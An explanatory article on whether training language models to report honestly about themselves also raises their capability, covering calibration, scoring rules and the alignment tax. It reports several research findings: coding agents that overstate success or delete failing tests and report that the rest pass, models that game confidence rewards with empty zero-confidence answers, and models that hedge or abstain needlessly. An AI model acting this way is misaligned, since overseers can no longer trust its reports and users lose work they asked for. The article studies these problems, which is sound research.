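# When honesty training also raises capability, and what that means for safety budgets

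## Honest self-report and how it is trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Self-reports are statements a model makes about itself or its work, such as how sure it is of an answer, whether it has an answer at all, or whether the program it just wrote works. People rely on self-reports more as they give models longer tasks and check less of the work themselves.

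Honesty training rewards a model for accurate self-reports. Developers have a safety reason to want it, since it is hard to supervise a system if you can't trust its account of its own work. In some experiments, the training also made models better at their tasks, while in others performance stayed flat or fell. Capability here means how well a model performs tasks, measured by its accuracy, its success rate or the computation it needs per solved task.

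### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A model can therefore be wrong without lying. If it learned the wrong length for a river and repeats that figure, it is honest but untruthful. If it learned the right length but gives a different one to please the user, it is neither honest nor truthful.

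Evans and colleagues wanted to hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, for two reasons. First, an outsider can check a statement against the world, but nobody has a dependable way to read the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system. Second, if training rewards a false statement and also requires honesty, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. They proposed that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods," statements so likely to be false that the system should have been able to tell.

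*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The researchers ask about a fact several times in neutral terms, then set a task that pressures the model to misstate it, such as drafting a press statement. An answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is correct. By this measure, GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, lied in 44.5% of the examples.

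Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, think the approach rests on too narrow an idea of honesty. On their account, an act is honest toward someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing. They retell the story of St. Athanasius, whose pursuers rowed up to him and asked where Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed on, misleading them with a statement he believed and that was true. A coding program that deletes three failing tests and then reports that all remaining tests pass also misleads with a true statement.

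The trust-based definition from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also covers strategic delusion. A system that adopts a false belief in order to state it is carrying out a dishonest scheme, even if the statement is sincere. The definition is less useful for another case Evans and colleagues describe, in which training gradually instills the false belief and nobody intends it. It is also hard to turn into a score, because what counts as cooperation depends on the system's social role, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider underspecified for AI. They also hold that honesty applies only to systems it makes sense to treat as persons.

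Much of this dispute matters less for self-reports. When a model writes that it ran the tests, it is making a claim about its own conduct, and we can check that claim against the command log without a theory of belief. Honesty training mostly works this way, by rewarding models for describing themselves accurately. This is closer to what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness.

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge (being aware of what one knows and doesn't know) and self-expression (stating it faithfully). A model may therefore give an inaccurate self-report either because it can't tell that its answer is wrong, or because it can tell but its training favors saying something else. Better self-knowledge could plausibly help with the task itself, but it is less clear why better self-expression would.

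### Four kinds of self-report

A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a database that won't start. The agent changes some code and runs 40 tests, three of which fail. It could now report on itself in several ways.

A model asked to fix code that fails three tests could report honestly on its work in several ways. It could state its confidence, such as a 60% chance that the fix works. It could abstain on part of the job by writing that it doesn't know why the tests fail instead of inventing a cause. It could judge its own answer by rereading the finished code and concluding that it is wrong, perhaps in time to try again. If it had made the failures disappear by deleting the tests, it could admit misconduct. Researchers have trained models to make such admissions in a confession, a separate report that follows the main answer.

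The first three depend heavily on self-knowledge. Admitting misconduct usually doesn't, because the deletion is right there in the agent's own record of commands.

Real coding agents misreport their work fairly often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the agents' logs and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted or didn't support. In one case, similar to the example above, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and assured the user that they would now exist. The tables were still missing because the routine discarded every instruction it received. The agent found this out only after the user restarted the server, hit the same errors and complained.

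That 37% isn't a rate of lying. Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, and classed 69% as overstated success, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Outright concealment looks less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut that looked like finished work. In 12 runs, most setups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, but two did so twice.

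Much of the trouble seems to be that agents don't know whether their own work is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a test of agents that build software in stages, agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Hidden tests passed in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent's own passing tests were almost no evidence that its work was right. One reason, given in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), is that an agent bases its tests on its own reading of the instructions, so if it misreads them, wrong code can still pass.

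But *Multi-step SWE* also describes many failures in which the session contained signs of the defect and the agent explained them away or stopped anyway. In at least 43 of 300 failures that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined, the agent's own test output had flagged a test that later failed in grading.

### Why training can reward guessing

Much of the research on honesty training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, and each answer receives a score. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model drifts toward whatever behavior gets the highest average score.

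The result of training therefore depends on how answers are scored. Models trained to reason usually get 1 point for an answer that matches the known solution and 0 for anything else. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but a plainer name is correctness-only training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same score as a confident falsehood.

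The arithmetic is short. Suppose a model's best guess at some question has a 10% chance of being right:

- Guessing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average.
- "I don't know" earns 0 points, every time.

Over a thousand such questions, guessing scores about 100 points and abstaining scores none. Guessing also produces about 900 false answers, which carry no penalty.

Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining even when the guess is unlikely to be correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Some possible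 answer must be correct, so at least one has a better-than-zero chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none.

Scoring only correctness also gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, because a correct answer earns 1 point whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence. Similarly, if an agent deletes failing tests and its score depends only on whether the remaining tests pass, it earns nothing for disclosing the deletion.

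Developers can train for honesty by adding a scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence, giving partial credit for abstaining, or grading a confession separately from the task. The credit for abstaining needs tuning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls a trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers.

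### Measuring calibration and accuracy

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model that states 75% confidence in each of a large batch of answers gets about three-quarters of them right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

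Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points, which papers usually report as 0.14. Overconfidence and underconfidence count equally, so the model's overconfidence in the first group and its slight underconfidence in the second both add to the error.

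Real errors can be much larger. Damani and colleagues trained a small model only for correctness on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37. These two figures add up to 1, as they would for a model that claimed near-total certainty about almost everything.

However, a low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence is very informative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. So researchers often also measure discrimination, which is whether a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

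Accuracy can also mislead when a model can decline to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and reported two figures for each model. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, so declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. Accuracy when answering is the share of correct answers among only the questions the model chose to answer.

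The two can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for a pair of its 2025 models, one that often abstained and one that almost never did. The last row follows from the others:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right (overall accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy when answering | 46% | 24% |

The guessing model scored two points higher on overall accuracy, but the cautious model was far more accurate on the questions it answered and gave about a third as many wrong answers.

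Wei and colleagues also combine the two figures into a single score, their harmonic mean, as does a later benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). The cautious model scores higher on this measure, about 30% to 24%. But a combined score can obscure where an improvement came from. If o4-mini had declined to answer 50 of every 75 questions it got wrong, its accuracy when answering would have doubled, from 24% to 49%, without any more right answers.

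A model that knows which questions to skip is useful, and a hospital or a law firm might pay well for it, but skipping the right questions isn't the same as solving more problems. For question answering, the clearest sign that honesty training has made a model more capable is a rise in overall accuracy.

### What a safety budget is

A safety budget is the staff, computing power and release time that an AI laboratory assigns to safety beyond what its product goals would fund. If a laboratory spends a month reducing invented answers because customers complain about them, that work is product development, even if it makes the model much safer. If it delays a release to find out whether its agent hides that it has deleted tests, and no customer would have noticed, the delay comes out of the safety budget.

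If training a model to report honestly on itself also makes it better at its job, laboratories would have a commercial reason to pay for that training, and it might need little money from safety budgets. For this to work, the gain would have to come from the honesty rather than from something else in the training, and it would have to extend to the self-reports that safety depends on. A company that sells a coding agent has good reason to want one that notices its own bugs, but may have less reason to want one that reports, unprompted, that it altered the tests.

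## What it means for honesty and capability to be complements or substitutes

Whether honesty and capability are complements or substitutes is really several questions, and their answers can differ. Honesty training could pay for itself by making a model better at its tasks. It could also pay for itself if honest reports become more valuable to customers as the model improves, whether or not the training helps with the tasks. Even if both are true, the training still uses staff and computing power that a laboratory could have spent on capability directly.

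### Spillover

Spillover is the change in capability that honesty training causes. Let c be a model's capability, measured here as overall accuracy, and let x be the hours of honesty training it receives, with everything else held fixed. Then:

spillover = ∂c/∂x

The spillover is the change in capability from one more hour of honesty training. If 50 hours take a model from 50% to 52% accuracy, the spillover averages +0.04 percentage points per hour. If accuracy falls to 48% instead, it averages −0.04.

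InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its earlier model GPT-3 on people's ratings of answers, may be an early example of negative spillover. OpenAI had told the raters to reward epistemic humility. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trained model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions with one fairly clear answer, and that the researchers suspected the instruction was partly to blame.

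Spillover can also run the other way, from capability training to honesty, and the two effects needn't have the same sign.

### Complements in value

Let V(h, c) be what a model is worth to its user, given its honesty h and its capability c. The two are complements in value if

∂²V/∂h∂c > 0

which means that a bit more honesty is worth more in a more capable model. If the derivative is negative, they are substitutes. Yildiz, in *Supermodularity*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, gives nearly the same condition for complementary activities, except that the derivative may also be zero. The condition concerns only what people gain from honesty and capability, and it is silent on how training produces either one.

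Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks. Each working fix earns the customer $10, and each broken fix that the customer uses costs $20. A dishonest agent reports success every time, so the customer has to use all of its fixes or none. An honest agent flags its failures, and the customer uses only the fixes that work.

| Tasks solved | Value with dishonest reports | Value with honest reports | Gain from honesty |
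|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 60% | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 90% | $700 | $900 | $200 |

In this example, honesty and capability are complements as the agent's success rate rises from 20% to 60%, because a better agent produces more good work that would go unused without honest reports. They are substitutes as the rate rises from 60% to 90%, because honest reports have fewer failures to catch. The turning point is a success rate of two-thirds, where using all of the agent's work becomes better than using none of it.

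However, customers may give a better agent bigger jobs. If the 90% agent gets tasks with ten times as much money at stake, honest reports are worth $2,000, far more than at 60%. So whether honesty keeps gaining value in very capable models depends on whether the stakes grow faster than the failure rate falls.

### Competition for resources

Yildiz separates complementary payoffs from complementary constraints. Activities are complementary in their constraints if doing one makes the other possible, or at least doesn't prevent it. A shared budget fails this test. If y is the hours of capability training and T is all the hours available, then:

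x + y ≤ T

A laboratory can afford to spend every hour on honesty, or every hour on capability, but not both.

Suppose an hour of honesty training adds 0.04 points of accuracy, as above, and an hour of capability training adds 0.10. A laboratory with 100 hours gains 10 points if it spends them all on capability training. If it splits the hours evenly, it gains 5 points from capability training and 2 from honesty training, for a total of 7, which is 3 points less. Each hour it moves from capability to honesty training reduces the total gain by 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 points. This loss disappears only if honesty training improves accuracy as fast as capability training does.

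Honesty training may still be worth funding when it lowers capability. The agent that solves 60% of its tasks and reports dishonestly is worth nothing to the customer in the table. If honesty training lowers its success rate to 55%, perhaps because it abandons some tasks it could have finished, the customer gets $550 of value. Conversely, honesty training might make the 90% agent more accurate just as honest reports become less valuable to its customers. And when a laboratory's machines sit idle over a holiday, honesty training doesn't compete with other work for computing power, whatever its effect on accuracy.

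### A weak model, a strong agent and a forecaster

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never invents anything, and it would get a perfect score on some honesty measures. For example, *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, measures how often a model abstains when it fails to give a correct answer. This model would score 100%, which is a good reason to measure knowledge separately, as the report does.

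If the silent model really can't answer any of the questions, its self-reports are accurate but nearly useless, because there are no good answers for them to pick out. This fits the case where honesty and capability are complements in value, since honesty becomes useful only once the model can answer something. But if the model could answer some questions and training taught it to stay silent, the spillover is about as bad as it could be, because overall accuracy falls to zero, and many of the self-reports are also false.

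Real models show a mild tradeoff between honesty and capability. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a hallucination rate of 7.3%, compared with 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3. But models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

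A strong agent with unreliable reports has the opposite problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, another copy of the same model reviewed the proposed code and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
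|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at separating good code from bad. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kaddour and colleagues point out that a company with well-calibrated estimates could accept the high-scoring work automatically and send the rest to human reviewers, but that delegating this way is dangerous when the estimates are poorly calibrated. At the prices in the earlier example, an agent that solves 35% of its tasks is worth nothing if its reports are dishonest and $350 if they are perfectly honest.

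Users already lose time to bad reports. When users in Yang and colleagues' sample challenged a false or unsupported claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user turns and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. About 40% of user messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions.

None of this is evidence of spillover. As Yang and colleagues note, an agent can report unfinished work accurately or successful work inaccurately. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, suboptimal or wrong. Faulty code produced an error message, but a breach of company policy usually didn't, so the agent had little feedback to learn from. Training it to be more modest would make its reports more accurate, but wouldn't by itself teach it the policy.

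Even after training, producing better reports can also take computing power away from other work. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The forecaster is different because its customers want probabilities, such as the chance of a drought. Training it to state accurate ones is therefore ordinary product development. One common training reward uses the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with rewards of this kind had lower Brier scores and calibration errors than the model they started from.

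If the Brier score is also the measure of capability, better calibration counts as better capability by definition, so the result is weak evidence of spillover. A more informative test is whether the forecaster's answers become more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that they did, but that a reward combining the Brier score with plain accuracy raised accuracy further without worsening the Brier score. The paper's explanation is that on hard questions, where the model's confidence is low, the Brier score changes little with whether the answer is right. So even a forecaster may need some training that rewards accuracy directly.

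### What the gain is compared with

Suppose a model reaches 56% accuracy after honesty training. Whether that is a gain depends on what else the laboratory could have had:

| Compared with | Accuracy | Effect of honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the training | 50% | +6 points |
| The same model after correctness-only training | 58% | −2 points |
| The same model after the best other use of the same computing power | 61% | −5 points |

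We can compare an honesty-trained model with the same model before training to see whether the training damaged it. But almost any training on relevant questions might raise accuracy, so a gain doesn't show that the honesty reward caused it. Comparing the honesty-trained model with one trained only for correctness on the same questions comes closer to isolating the reward's effect. To predict what a laboratory would do if it cared only about capability, we need to compare honesty training with the best alternative to it. This comparison is the hardest to run because somebody has to find that alternative.

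Claims that a safer training method also improves capability depend on what the method is compared with. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), researchers trained models to grade solutions to math problems, using feedback either on every step or only on the final result. They then generated many solutions to each problem and had each grader pick the best. The grader trained on steps picked correct solutions more often, and OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that a safer method had also improved performance. This compares the method with ordinary capability training, and leaves open whether the effort of rating every step would have achieved more elsewhere. A response with the same title on the forum LessWrong objected that the experiments only measured capability and didn't test the method for safety.

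A very cheap alternative to training a model for calibration is to leave it unchanged and fit a simple formula that converts its stated confidence into a more accurate figure. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for experiments that compare this kind of external correction with training on scoring rules, using the same data, model and computing power. Existing comparisons are often less controlled. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, for instance, the models generated different amounts of text during training, so the differences in results between rewards may partly reflect computing power.

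Rescaling a model's confidence estimates is inexpensive and can work surprisingly well. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews and got a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting instruction. But rescaling leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it can't help a reviewer tell working code from broken code. To justify its higher cost, honesty training has to help with that or improve the work itself.

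### The alignment tax

Researchers usually call the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer an "alignment tax". Wiktionary's entry for the term traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the alignment tax as the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, but they allowed that there could also be bonuses. A prompt that encouraged models to be helpful, honest and harmless made small models worse at coding but improved the larger ones, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage,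 showed a small tax. Askell and colleagues also thought their honesty tests were probably the ones most correlated with capability, which makes it harder to tell whether a higher score reflects more honesty or more capability.

Training InstructGPT lowered performance on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and recovered most of it by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training. They warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Training the largest InstructGPT model took little extra computing power, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed.

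But people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The same kind of training lowered scores on some tests but greatly improved responses to customers' requests. Whether the tax is positive or negative therefore depends on how capability is measured, as well as on the comparison.

Some later definitions rule out a gain from the start. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "safety tax" as a loss of general performance that inevitably follows from training on safety data. Such losses do occur, and they vary a lot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) adjusted how strongly alignment training affected two small models and tested them with it off and on:

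| Model | TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | GSM8K (grade-school math) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 → 61.1 | 57.0 → 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 → 61.1 | 82.2 → 65.5 |

Alignment training covers much more than honesty, though, and can make self-reports worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibration declined as developers trained models to be useful assistants. An alignment tax measured on alignment training as a whole is therefore weak evidence about honesty training.

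We can write the tax of honesty training as the comparison model's capability minus the honest model's. The model that reached 56% accuracy has a tax of −6, 2 or 5 points, depending on the row of the table.

A zero tax means the honest model is exactly as capable as the alternative. markovial and Dakara, writing on the Alignment Forum, call this the best case because nobody would then have a performance reason to deploy the unaligned system. A maximum tax is the other extreme, where aligning a system eliminates all of its performance.

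*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains an "honest persona" in a separate set of parameters and switches it on to review the main model's answer only after that answer is complete. This design guarantees a zero tax because the honesty training can't make the main model's answers worse, but it can't improve them either. Honesty and capability still compete for resources, since the reviews take extra computation. Because of the cost, the researchers trained each version of their largest model only once.

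A negative alignment tax means that the honest model is more capable than the alternative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, argues that researchers should look for techniques that make systems more capable by aligning them. One commenter replied that alignment still carries a positive tax if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to get the same capability. The writers answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way.

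Another commenter argued that a tax can't really fall below zero, since a developer could keep whatever improved performance and drop the rest. By that argument, if a model improves because honesty training teaches it to check its work, a laboratory could train the checking and skip the honest report. The writers replied that in some techniques the two improvements are inseparable. An experiment could test whether this is true of any particular kind of self-report.

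A third commenter pointed out that the average effect of alignment work on capability is separate from how much harder it is to build a safe, transformative AI system than a dangerous one. Alignment research could improve today's products while the safe system remained more expensive to build.

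## Training models to state calibrated confidence

When a model attaches a probability to each answer, a developer can grade both the answer and the probability. This makes it easy to test for spillover, since researchers can add a reward for accurate confidence to training that otherwise rewards only correctness, then measure any change in accuracy.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if people get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score from the previous section is proper.

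Damani and colleagues built a training reward from it. A model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If it states confidence q, it earns:

- 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right
- −q² when the answer is wrong

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward depends on what it states:

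| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Honesty pays best here, and a little algebra shows that it always does. If the answer has probability p of being right, then:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it disappears when q = p. An honest model therefore scores p² on average, which means an answer more likely to be right still scores higher. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, while one with a 40% chance scores 0.16. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules work too, provided their penalties are bounded and a right answer earns enough points.

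The new reward changes how much a model gains by improving. Under correctness-only training, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average score. Under the new reward, with honest confidence, the same improvement adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The incentive to improve is therefore weaker on hard questions and stronger on easy ones, although a worse answer never scores higher on average.

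### Rewards that favor wrong answers

Awarding a point for a right answer is essential. With the squared penalty alone, an honest model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 points on average, while a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated zero confidence would lose nothing.

Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained for correctness. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and its calibration error was 0. When they applied the penalty only to the part of the response where the model discusses and states its confidence, accuracy held at 62%.

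Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behavior confidence reward hacking and show that it can also be selective. Suppose a developer keeps the point for a right answer but doubles the squared penalty. An honest model then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by answering the easier questions properly and giving up on the rest.

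Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with several rewards. One set of questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. They removed two passages from each question at random, so some questions lacked information that the model needed:

| Reward | Giving up pays when the chance of being right is | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
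|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared penalty | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus doubled squared penalty | Below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | Below 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about 15% of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, roughly as the arithmetic predicts. It answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

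The logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it grows without limit as a model's confidence in a right answer approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed reward for correctness can always offset this penalty. They trained a model on a guessing game with five options and little information, and under the logarithmic penalty it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Under the squared penalty, it made valid guesses and was right 34% of the time.

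A bad incentive doesn't always produce bad behavior, though. Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter HotpotQA model still scored 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty, close to the 62.1% it reached with the squared penalty. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the doubled penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, but barely affected it on BigMath, another set. The model solved only about 32% of the hard BigMath problems, so giving up on many of them should have earned more reward. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking happens in practice.

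A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good results either. Tan and colleagues tested seven reward functions that encourage honest confidence and never favor a worse answer. Accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of what correctness-only training achieved. The exception was a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties, which cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. The hybrid's incentives don't explain this drop. The theory identifies the behavior that earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behavior, and Tan and colleagues list the stability of reinforcement learning among their study's limitations.

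### What happened to accuracy

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 math problems, and compared each with correctness-only training on the same questions. Calibration error is in parentheses:

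| Trained on | Tested on | Correctness-only training | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% (0.37) | 62.1% (0.03) |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9% (0.46) | 56.2% (0.21) |
| Math | Math | 72.9% (0.26) | 72.7% (0.10) |
| Math | Five other tests | 52.5% (0.49) | 50.9% (0.25) |

The model became much better calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on, but its accuracy fell slightly, by less than a point.

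The 2.3-point rise on other tests after HotpotQA training looks more like positive spillover, but a gain appeared in only one of four experiments. After math training, accuracy on other tests fell by 1.6 points. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models, it fell from 50.8% to 49.3% for OLMo-2 and was practically unchanged for Qwen3-8B, at 65.5% and 65.6%. The model that gained also wrote longer responses than its correctness-only counterpart, which could also explain the difference.

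One of the math-trained versions had the best calibration but was much less accurate than the rest on other tests, scoring 43.8%. Before the math training, Damani and colleagues had taught it to write better discussions of its uncertainty by having it imitate 500 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They read its responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the lost accuracy was due to a formatting fault.

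A laboratory could instead train a second model to predict when the answering model is right, leaving the answering model unchanged. Damani and colleagues tested this too. On HotpotQA, the second model's calibration error was 0.07, close to the honesty-trained model's 0.03. On math problems, it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.78 against 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But after HotpotQA training, it was worse at telling them apart on unfamiliar tests (0.58 against 0.68). The laboratory would also have to run two large models instead of one. The case for training the answering model itself for honesty is therefore strongest when customers use it for tasks its developers didn't train it on.

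### Choosing answers by confidence

Calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy after training. A common way to get better answers is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Confidence-weighted voting instead counts each answer in proportion to the model's confidence in it.

Suppose a model answers a question about a date five times:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Votes | Weighted votes |
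|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1921 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |

A plain vote picks 1912, and a vote weighted by stated confidence picks 1921. If the model is usually right when it states high confidence, weighting will correct more votes than it spoils. Weighting doesn't help if the model states 0.95 every time, because the weighted vote always matches the plain one.

Damani and colleagues tried this with their HotpotQA-trained model on seven tests. Weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting, picking the single most confident answer, or weighting answers by the probability the model assigned to its own text.

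Here honesty produces capability, since the gain comes directly from the self-report. But the method takes more compute to run, because the model has to answer every question many times. All the answers also came from the honesty-trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that this model would beat one trained only for correctness that used plain voting.

Confidence can also be useful during training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that reads out the model's confidence in a form that training can adjust directly, instead of having the model write it as a number. The method then weights each practice answer based on the gap between the confidence and the outcome. Accuracy and calibration both improved in math and programming, and the weighting itself raised accuracy.

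This is some of the most direct evidence that better-calibrated confidence can make a model more capable. But the method needs the confidence estimates only during training, so a laboratory could gain the accuracy without ever showing them to users, much as the critic of negative alignment taxes in the previous section predicted.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Three papers from 2026 trained further models with Damani and colleagues' reward, to compare it with new methods of their own. They are Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*; Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*; and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with correctness-only training. All the models trained on math problems:

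| Source | Model | Math | Other tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | −7.4 | +1.7 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 7B | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 30B | −0.7 | −6.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | −0.9 | Not reported |

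The reward lowered math accuracy every time, usually by less than a point. The three later papers each present a rival method, so this one may have been tuned less carefully there than it was by its inventors, Damani and colleagues. But their own figures also show lower math accuracy.

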